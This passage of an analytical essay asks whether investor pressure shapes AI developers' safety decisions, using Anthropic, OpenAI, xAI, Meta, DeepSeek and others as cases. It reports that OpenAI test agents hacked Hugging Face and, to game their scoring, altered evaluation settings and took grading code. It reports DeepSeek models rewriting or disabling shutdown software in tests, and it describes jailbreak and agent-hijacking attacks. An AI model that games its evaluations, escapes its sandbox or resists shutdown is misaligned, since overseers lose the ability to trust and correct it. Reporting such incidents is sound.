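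### The delay announced on 30 November

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, according to NPR. He announced a delay eleven days later.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. Amodei's essay supports the second version. In a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

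Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Delaying it would probably delay the model's release too, but customers wouldn't notice for some time. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and continue other research.

Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

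In the preceding months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A hundred people are about 2% of its workforce but a much larger share of those who can do this work, and Anthropic can't replace them quickly. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

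The third measure was a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days after it finishes training a new model before using that model to help develop later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted a law requiring all leading developers to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. But he thought pausing AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

These steps went further than Anthropic had promised. Mowshowitz had taken the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone. Soon after investors bought shares, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors, contrary to what anyone who had read the prospectus that way would have expected.

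Amodei's idea of slowing down still allows faster progress than before. On the day of the listing, he compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles per hour and could now reach 200. He suggested that Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model properly. If that comparison is accurate, shareholders who want growth are still getting more of it than a year ago.

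### Why the shares rose

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School had told NPR that the share price would react if Anthropic made safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then have reason to pressure the company. But when the price reacted on 30 November, it rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. This added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value and, on paper, roughly $3.5 billion to each founder's stake.

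The shares had been moving sharply since the listing:

| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, after an offer price of $83 | First day of trading |
| 20 November | Closed at $88.30 | Concern about shares that insiders could sell later |
| 24 November | Fell about 9%, to below $83 | Other AI shares fell too |
| 27 November | Rose 11%, to $91.88 | American share indexes rose |
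| 30 November | Rose 15.9%, to $106.45 | Training delay, encryption research, rising technology shares |
| 3 December | Rose 8.3%, to a record close | |

Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026) reported the fall on 24 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) noted that the recovery began before Amodei published his essay. The price rose by almost 29% over two trading days, and the first 11% came on the Friday, before investors knew about the delay.

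Anthropic's shares may also have risen on the Monday for reasons unrelated to its caution. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report, suggested that Anthropic's attention to safety had increased trust in the company, but also that some investors were buying because the shares had been cheap. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. Some investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because the discovery showed how capable its models were.

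The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose 1.45%, so the general market explains only a small part of the increase. Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 7.4%, which is 8.5 percentage points less than Anthropic's gain, but Google owns Anthropic shares and may have risen partly for that reason. The timing doesn't show what caused the rise either, because Anthropic was up about 7% when the market opened, shortly after the essay appeared, and investors already knew of the encryption rumours from the weekend.

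The shares continued to rise that week. On 1 December, an analyst at the investment bank Baird recommended buying them and argued that investors had become too pessimistic about AI, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Two days later, the shares closed at another record, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a brief report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The delay clearly didn't hurt the share price much, though these gains aren't enough to conclude that investors rewarded it.

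### Independence or a cheap gesture

The delay can support the view that Anthropic's managers are independent of their shareholders. On the Wednesday before the essay, the shares had closed slightly below the offer price. A manager worried mainly about the share price would be unlikely to announce then that the company's next model would be late. Insiders' next chance to sell was also only two weeks away, so a bad reaction could have cost the company's staff a lot of money.

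A six-week delay can also matter in this industry. Amodei pointed out that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor that carried on as before, the delay would erase almost half of its lead. The transfers also took away staff who would otherwise have been improving the company's products.

A sceptic could accept all these facts and still conclude that the delay cost Anthropic little. It barely reduced sales in the current quarter, because the delayed model didn't exist yet. If the new model raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate, all of it after the model's original release date. That is less than half a percent of the rise in its market value on 30 November.

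Anthropic had spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, so six weeks of chips freed from pretraining could help it serve customers or improve models it had already trained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably speak out if the pause were a sham. That is plausible, especially since Anthropic has outside evaluators working inside the company, but the evaluators would have to examine how it used the chips.

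The estimated effect on risk is also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that the pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait had a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

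Lifland's estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and they don't cover the benefit of better security in the meantime. But if he is roughly right, the measure that made headlines did less to slow AI than the one most reports treated as minor.

Anthropic may also have gained goodwill in Washington. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed new laws, and a company is more persuasive when it already follows part of its own proposal. Six weeks from the end of November is also close to the start of the new Congress in January, as another commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted with some suspicion. The timing makes the delay less of a sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the delay was insincere, since a company can please lawmakers and reduce risk at the same time.

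Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The two decisions on training in 2026 fit that description. In February, Anthropic gave up a rule that could have forced it to stop, and in November it chose to delay a model under a standard it had recently set. Because managers were free not to wait, the delay is weak evidence of what they would do if waiting were expensive.

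Even the order of events is uncertain. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the higher standard, and it had planned to start pretraining in November, so managers may have made the decision before the shares started trading. The first staff transfers also began in earlier months. If the decision came before the listing, the delay shows how Anthropic behaved when it was about to list, and shows only that managers didn't reverse the decision once it had listed.

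Stein's model wouldn't have predicted much trouble over this delay anyway, because Anthropic told investors what it was doing and why. A better test would come if an AI model were ready to sell but needed another month of checks, near the end of a quarter in which revenue looked disappointing.

The delay is evidence that Anthropic puts safety first only to the extent that a company that puts its share price first would be less likely to announce one. Suppose a company that puts safety first would announce such a delay 60% of the time, and one that puts its share price first would do so 30% of the time because it costs little and is popular. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then think it 67% likely that Anthropic puts safety first. If the second kind of company would do it half the time, the figure falls to 55%. These percentages are invented, but a decision that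 either kind of company might make is only weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

Anthropic has not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company. Its first results will cover the period to the end of December, and up to 1.7 billion more shares can come onto the market two trading days after it publishes them. By then, managers will also have had to decide whether to extend the six-week delay. Extending it after a competitor has released a stronger model and the shares have fallen would be much better evidence of independence than the original delay, which coincided with a record share price.

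## OpenAI, xAI and the long-listed technology companies

Anthropic's record alone can't show which of its pressures come from being listed. OpenAI isn't listed but has similar competitors and computing bills. xAI became part of a listed company in June 2026, and Google and Meta have been listed for more than a decade. If all these developers hurry for the same reasons, being listed probably isn't the main one.

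### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus. It was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to list as early as the autumn, but within three weeks it was leaning towards 2027. Its bankers had warned that sharp swings in technology shares, including those of newly listed SpaceX, might put off small investors, according to 新浪财经's *美媒：OpenAI倾向于等到2027年再进行IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American press report. Altman was urging his advisers to aim for a valuation of $1 trillion.

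In September, Altman gave safety as the reason for waiting to list OpenAI. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, quoted him as saying the company felt no pressure to list. But Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that a 2027 listing had been expected for months, and that there had been at least three explanations for the timing: valuation, readiness and now safety.

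Safety is a plausible reason because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in August the company found that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking. Price had also become less of an obstacle. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, more than Altman's target in June, although OpenAI now thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

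However, OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, so the July attack can't have prompted it. *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) reports that the market for new listings was also stalling by late September. Safety and money overlap here too, since investors would probably pay less for a company whose agents had just broken into another company's systems. Safety may well have strengthened the case for waiting, but it wasn't the original reason.

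OpenAI also had one less financial reason to hurry its listing, because waiting until 2027 would no longer delay money from Amazon. In February, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion. GeekWire reported that Amazon had to pay $35 billion of this only if OpenAI listed or reached a milestone not disclosed in the published contract, though it could choose to pay sooner. By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The listing clause can't have forced the payment, because it would take effect only after OpenAI published a prospectus.

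Postponing a listing isn't in itself a safety choice, because it doesn't delay a model or add a test. Altman's explanation still gives some support to critics of stock markets if he meant that a listing would interfere with urgent safety work, but he may only have meant that it was a bad time to sell shares.

### Pressure from private investors

OpenAI kept courting investors after the postponement. In the same week as Altman's interview, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investment conference that revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July. OpenAI had agreed in the spring to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The $122 billion was nearly six times its 2025 operating loss, but by September OpenAI was seeking more funding.

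| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI wanted | How investors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | A valuation of $1.5 trillion | Offered $1.2 trillion |
| Late September | $30 billion at $1.4 trillion | Demand fell short |
| End of October | $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | Some cut their commitments |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | Had committed about $11 billion |

The stock market affected this funding round even though OpenAI was not listed. Some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell in October, when Alphabet lost 12% in a day after publishing its results, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI also wanted to finish the round before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors, but it missed that deadline.

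By December, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that one financial adviser told the *Financial Times* none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. The adviser also described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The listing had slipped to the first half of 2027.

In late 2026, Stein's model fitted OpenAI better than it fitted Anthropic, its listed competitor, because OpenAI needed to sell shares soon and Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion. A disappointing quarter or a long delay to a new model could have reduced the amount OpenAI raised. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason than Anthropic to cut safety work to please investors, though this doesn't show that it did so.

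### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

Being private didn't prevent serious accidents at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November, on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

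A rush to test new models may have contributed, but companies with other kinds of owners had similar problems. Anthropic, which was then private, disclosed security incidents involving its models around the same time. In early August, Meta, which has long been listed, disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta attributed the hack to an independent testing company's mistake in setting up the test.

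OpenAI responded to the July attack by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it decided that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this training was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

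The pause fits the definition of a safety choice. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

Forkast called the pause the first time a leading developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. But a company that cared only about profit might also have paused, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

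The pause also doesn't seem to have kept Astra off the market for long. On 10 September, 23 days after describing the pause, OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT for banks that used GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have finished the necessary checks by then, and its largest training run may still have been on hold.

Anthropic paused some of its training in the same period (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies were private and had just had incidents, so the incidents may explain their caution better than their ownership does. Anthropic's longer delay in November came after its listing and, according to Amodei, was not prompted by an incident. On this limited evidence, private developers don't seem more willing to stop than listed ones.

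### Selling shares without a stock exchange

OpenAI's tender offers have let current and former employees sell about $15 billion of shares without a listing. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024. In October 2025, staff sold another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, Sharecast News (2025) reported. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion.

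More than 600 people took part in OpenAI's October share sale, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026), whose headline uses a later valuation. Those 75 received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. Such sales can make staff rich enough to resign over a safety decision even if the company never lists.

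In August 2026, OpenAI staff sold about $7 billion more in shares at a valuation of $852 billion. Outside investors usually buy the shares in a tender offer, but this time OpenAI bought them itself, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Weeks later, it asked investors for up to $30 billion. The $7 billion could have paid for computing or testing, and is almost two thirds of what OpenAI had secured from investors by December.

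Fortune (2025) explained that Meta had been offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a tender offer, which lets employees sell their shares for cash, could help OpenAI persuade staff to stay. The pressure to give employees cash comes partly from competitors and would exist even without outside shareholders. A self-funded firm would have to match those offers from its profits or lose staff.

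A tender offer may distort safety decisions less than a stock market does, because its price doesn't move every day. According to 李's *IPO前再套现*, OpenAI had planned the August sale before its spring funding round. The company's pause in training that month was unlikely to reduce what employees received for the shares they sold. At Anthropic, an announcement can change the value of everyone's shares within minutes.

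A crisis just before a tender offer can cost employees a lot of money, and OpenAI's staff faced that possibility when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. After a listing, employees would face a smaller risk every day instead of an occasional large one.

### xAI before and after it joined SpaceX

xAI belonged to a private company that Elon Musk controlled and that also owned the social network X. In February 2026, he announced a merger with SpaceX that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was still private, so xAI changed owner about four months before its shares reached a stock exchange.

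Before the merger, xAI was a private company with an unusually powerful founder and a poor safety record. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 update meant to correct what Musk saw as political bias led the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce antisemitic propaganda. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a report on its safety tests. It published one in August, along with rules for managing severe risks.

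Two former employees gave a harsher account of xAI's daily practice to The Verge, as reported by The Decoder. One described "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and said Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Former staff also complained that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have left with grievances, but neither Musk's view of safety measures nor the effort to catch up involves demands from shareholders.

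A lack of money may have made things worse. xAI's parent company had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that safety suffers in such a company and that a merger with a richer business might help.

There is little sign of improvement between the merger and the listing. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure about a week after the merger. He thanked Musk publicly, so his departure isn't evidence of a dispute over safety. When critics asked who was now responsible for safety, Musk replied that it was everyone's job and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. In March, he wrote that xAI was being rebuilt from its foundations.

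Preparing to list forced SpaceX to describe the cost of Grok's behaviour. In April, it warned that investigations into sexually abusive images might shut it out of some markets, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It had reserved more than $500 million for possible losses in court, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That was less than 1% of what SpaceX raised in June, so the expected cost was too small to trouble many investors.

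SpaceX presented the looser settings linked to these problems as products. In its filing, quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, the company described the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode as designed for more candid and irreverent results. It disclosed the risk to investors but didn't promise to remove its cause.

SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out Musk's March comment about rebuilding xAI, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group wanted to know whether xAI was still worth as much after so many staff had left. Shareholders can ask useful questions about a safety team's departure for purely financial reasons, though the answer to this one wouldn't have told them whether Grok was safe.

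Too little public evidence of xAI's safety practice since June is available to tell whether the listing changed it. The company's owner, staff and finances had all changed in the five months before the listing, and regulators were already investigating it, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to going public. Useful signs would include xAI publishing safety reports before it releases new models, or dropping a popular but risky feature.

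### Google and Meta after years on the stock market

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests. Critics suspected that Google was putting speed first to keep up with its competitors. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short version of the card in April.

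In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had released a model a few weeks before publishing the model card with the test results. Waiting for the card would have delayed the release, but outsiders would have had the results when people began using the model. xAI, then a private company, made a similar choice with Grok 4 a few months after Google's release.

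Meta faced a more serious accusation that August, when the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them. Horwitz also reported that Zuckerberg had earlier criticised managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

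Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders couldn't have forced him to loosen the rules. He may have cared about the share price anyway, since his fortune depends on it. But a more direct reason to loosen them is that Meta earns money when people keep using its products. A self-funded company that sold subscriptions to a chatbot would also lose income if users found it boring.

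Meta seems to have responded quickly to publicity, removing the passages after Horwitz asked about them. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that listed firms get more media attention. But reporters first had to obtain an internal document. Although Meta had been listed for 13 years, parents could not have learned from its required financial reports what the chatbots were allowed to say.

### What insiders think drives the speed

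On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private at the time.

The employees made their main request to a government rather than to their own boards or investors. That suggests they saw a problem that no single company could solve, as in the earlier models of AI races. It doesn't prove that investors are harmless, because many employees own shares in their companies and may find it easier to ask for rules that bind everyone than to criticise the people who fund their pay.

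Other insiders emphasized money more. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep improving their models to justify the valuations at which they hoped to go public. She also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion over five years on expanding AI. Developers have to earn a return on that spending, and customers can switch to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

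Customers can also object to caution. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that some start-ups that build on the two companies' models were alarmed when the companies promised to slow down. A start-up that has promised its own customers a better product next spring may need a better model by then. Relying on sales may therefore not make a developer careful, since its customers may want the next model as soon as investors do.

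Competition between countries adds to the pressure. President Trump wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he wouldn't slow AI down, so a developer that wants to wait can expect little government help in holding back its competitors. Executives also have an incentive to stress foreign competition, because it gives them a respectable reason to do what would make them money anyway.

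Not everyone at these companies accepts these reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that people who work on more powerful models "are doing something wrong". He still gives talks to current employees, and said that staff repeatedly ask one another whether they should stop.

The companies in these cases faced competition under every form of ownership. OpenAI hurried to raise money before Anthropic listed, xAI's staff felt they were always catching up, and critics thought Google had released a model too soon in an effort to keep pace. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening its promise to pause. All of them also need to keep their customers or users, as well as researchers whom competitors want to hire.

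Investor pressure differs among these companies. OpenAI is losing money and has to persuade investors every few months to keep funding it. Google and Meta can pay for research from advertising, but their share prices react to each set of financial results. Former xAI employees mainly blamed Musk's own beliefs for the company's approach to safety, and neither private ownership nor a listing restrains him from acting on those beliefs while he keeps control.

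## AI developers that fund themselves

Self-funded firms should show how much AI developers rush when they face competition but no pressure from investors. However, few such firms exist. DeepSeek, the best-known example, took outside money in 2026, and the others sell narrower products than the leading developers do.

| Company | What it sells | Who paid for its growth | Outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
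| Midjourney | Subscriptions to an image and video generator | Its subscribers | None, its founder said in August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Access to language models that anyone can also download | A hedge fund, High-Flyer, until mid-2026 | Since June 2026 |
| Surge AI | Training data that people write and grade | Its customers | Was seeking its first in July 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing by late 2025 | Venture funds and technology companies | Since 2024 |

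### Midjourney and its subscribers

Midjourney's program turns a typed description into a picture. Its founder, David Holz, opened it to the public in July 2022, and within weeks he told the technology site The Register that the company was profitable. Disney and Universal, which later sued Midjourney, put its 2024 revenue at $300 million.

Holz told The Verge in the summer of 2022 that he had no investors and felt no pressure to sell the company or take it public. He wanted somewhere to spend the next ten years working on projects he thought mattered. Wanting to choose his own work doesn't commit him to caution, but an owner with that freedom can also choose to wait.

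In March 2023, fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, both made with Midjourney, spread across the internet. The company ended its free trials within days. Its founder, David Holz, said this was because too many people were opening throwaway accounts while chips were short, although it looked like a safety decision.

Midjourney's funding plausibly explains that decision. Suppose a month of free trials costs $200,000 in computing, and 1,000 of the people who try the program then subscribe at $10 a month. Their payments would take 20 months to cover the cost. A company with venture money might accept that for the sake of growth, but one that pays for computing out of subscriptions has good reason to stop the trials. Ending them probably also reduced abuse, because people who wanted to make fake pictures then had to pay and leave their card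 details. But the decision made sense for both safety and financial reasons, so it's weak evidence that Midjourney put safety first.

Midjourney began blocking pictures of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in early 2024, before the American election. Its funding doesn't explain the decision, since OpenAI, which had plenty of investors, had already announced that its image generator would refuse to make pictures of candidates. Midjourney also had more to fix, because it produced misleading election pictures in 65% of attempts when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators that winter. The rate across all four was 41%.

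Midjourney's copyright disputes concern people who aren't its customers. Holz told Forbes in 2022 that the company hadn't asked artists for permission to train on their work, saying it had no practical way to trace the owners of a hundred million images. A group of artists sued Midjourney and other image companies in January 2023. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, alleging that Midjourney had ignored their requests to stop copying their characters, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued that September. Midjourney argued that the law allows this kind of training.

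Subscribers who enjoy making pictures of Darth Vader have no reason to cancel over the copyright dispute. The damages may not hurt Midjourney much either. Disney and Universal listed about 150 works, and a court can normally award at most $150,000 for each, or about $22.5 million in all. That is less than a month of Midjourney's 2024 revenue, although an order to stop the copying could cost far more. Investor-funded companies also trained on copyrighted pictures, so the lack of investors neither caused nor prevented Midjourney's decision to do so.

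Midjourney publishes rules for its users, but through 2025 it released new models without the long safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with theirs. A firm with no investors has few people it must explain itself to, and someone choosing an image generator is unlikely to ask for test results.

### DeepSeek's hedge fund and its new investors

Liang Wenfeng already had a rich hedge fund, High-Flyer, when he founded DeepSeek. In a translated interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he explained that he set up DeepSeek as a separate company because its language models had no direct connection with finance. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reported that High-Flyer paid for everything, and that DeepSeek worked on basic technology rather than commercial applications and had no plans to raise money.

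Liang disliked venture investors' interest in quick returns. "I don't want to share control of my company," he said in a 2023 interview that Dataconomy (2025) quoted. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that the obstacle was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

Three years later, money had become a problem too. Of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised in the round that closed in June 2026, about 20 billion (roughly $3 billion) was Liang's own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). At a meeting in May, he had told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. In July, he suspended talks on a second round, partly because online posts about what he had told investors annoyed him, according to Fortune (2026). His willingness to turn investors away for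 that reason suggests that he doesn't take orders from them.

DeepSeek raised another $15 billion from investors in October, nearly twice its original target, and was preparing for a possible listing in Shanghai early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). This round and the previous one brought in about $22 billion in total.

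DeepSeek sought outside funding mainly to pay for computing. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) thought that DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and that most leading Chinese models would have 5 to 8 trillion within a year. DeepSeek was also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. It needed money for staff too. ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of its researchers, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026), a Chinese financial report, and DeepSeek, with about 300 employees, wanted 150 more. DeepSeek thus eventually faced the same pressures that led OpenAI and Anthropic to seek investors, though its founder had tried hard to avoid them.

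High-Flyer's funding plausibly explains why DeepSeek releases its models' weights, since DeepSeek didn't depend on sales. It charged very little even to customers who used the models on its own servers.

Giving away a model's weights sacrifices revenue, but it doesn't clearly lower risk. Outside researchers can examine the model, which helps them find faults. But suppose Larch released its weights in January and discovered in March that the model was good at writing malicious software. It could fix the copy on its own servers, but not the thousands of copies already on other people's computers.

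### What testers found in DeepSeek's models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones while High-Flyer was still paying for DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, gives results for two kinds of attack.

In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the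 hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

CAISI isn't neutral. President Trump's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But the research group FAR.AI found the same weakness in DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model, whose safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of attempts (*Security Stress Test*, May 2026).

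DeepSeek's funding doesn't explain these weak safeguards. Liang had no outside investors asking for their money back, and he said he had enough to spend. He could have delayed a model for three months of safety work without anyone's approval. Perhaps he had too few chips to spare or cared more about capability.

DeepSeek's safeguards improved after it took outside money. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that safety had "improved substantially" between the 24 April and 13 August versions of the model. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round between those dates. It paid for the assessment, but agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the tests or the findings.

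Investors may have contributed to that. A company preparing to list would want an independent safety assessment to show them, and DeepSeek had hired a bank for its listing by early September. DeepSeek could also have been responding to a year of bad test results, or have had more time. Still, its founder and most of its technology stayed the same between April and August, so comparing the company across those months is a closer comparison than comparing it with another developer. The comparison offers some evidence against the claim that outside money makes a developer careless.

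The August model still had large safety gaps. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails, which are extra checks around a model, restored between 18 and 47 points. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown instructions in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computers can leave the guardrails off.

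In Concordia AI's comparison, DeepSeek's August model with guardrails on was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, including those from Z.ai, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, and Moonshot, a private company with outside investors. DeepSeek's unusual funding history made no obvious difference to that result.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, which took no money from DeepSeek, tested a smaller model that the company released in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that this model also did better than earlier V4 models. When warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise a test, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

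### A supplier without investors

Surge AI funded its growth with revenue from AI developers. It pays people, many of them specialists, to write and grade the examples that developers use in training. Edwin Chen founded the company in 2020, and it had taken no outside investment when its revenue passed $1 billion in 2024. Scale AI, a competitor with many investors, had less revenue that year.

Surge's customers have included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which can measure whether a batch of data improved a model. They can judge what they buy much better than a law firm using Larch's program could, so the theory of customer discipline should apply unusually well to Surge. But Surge doesn't have to choose between quality and sales, because good data helps it sell more.

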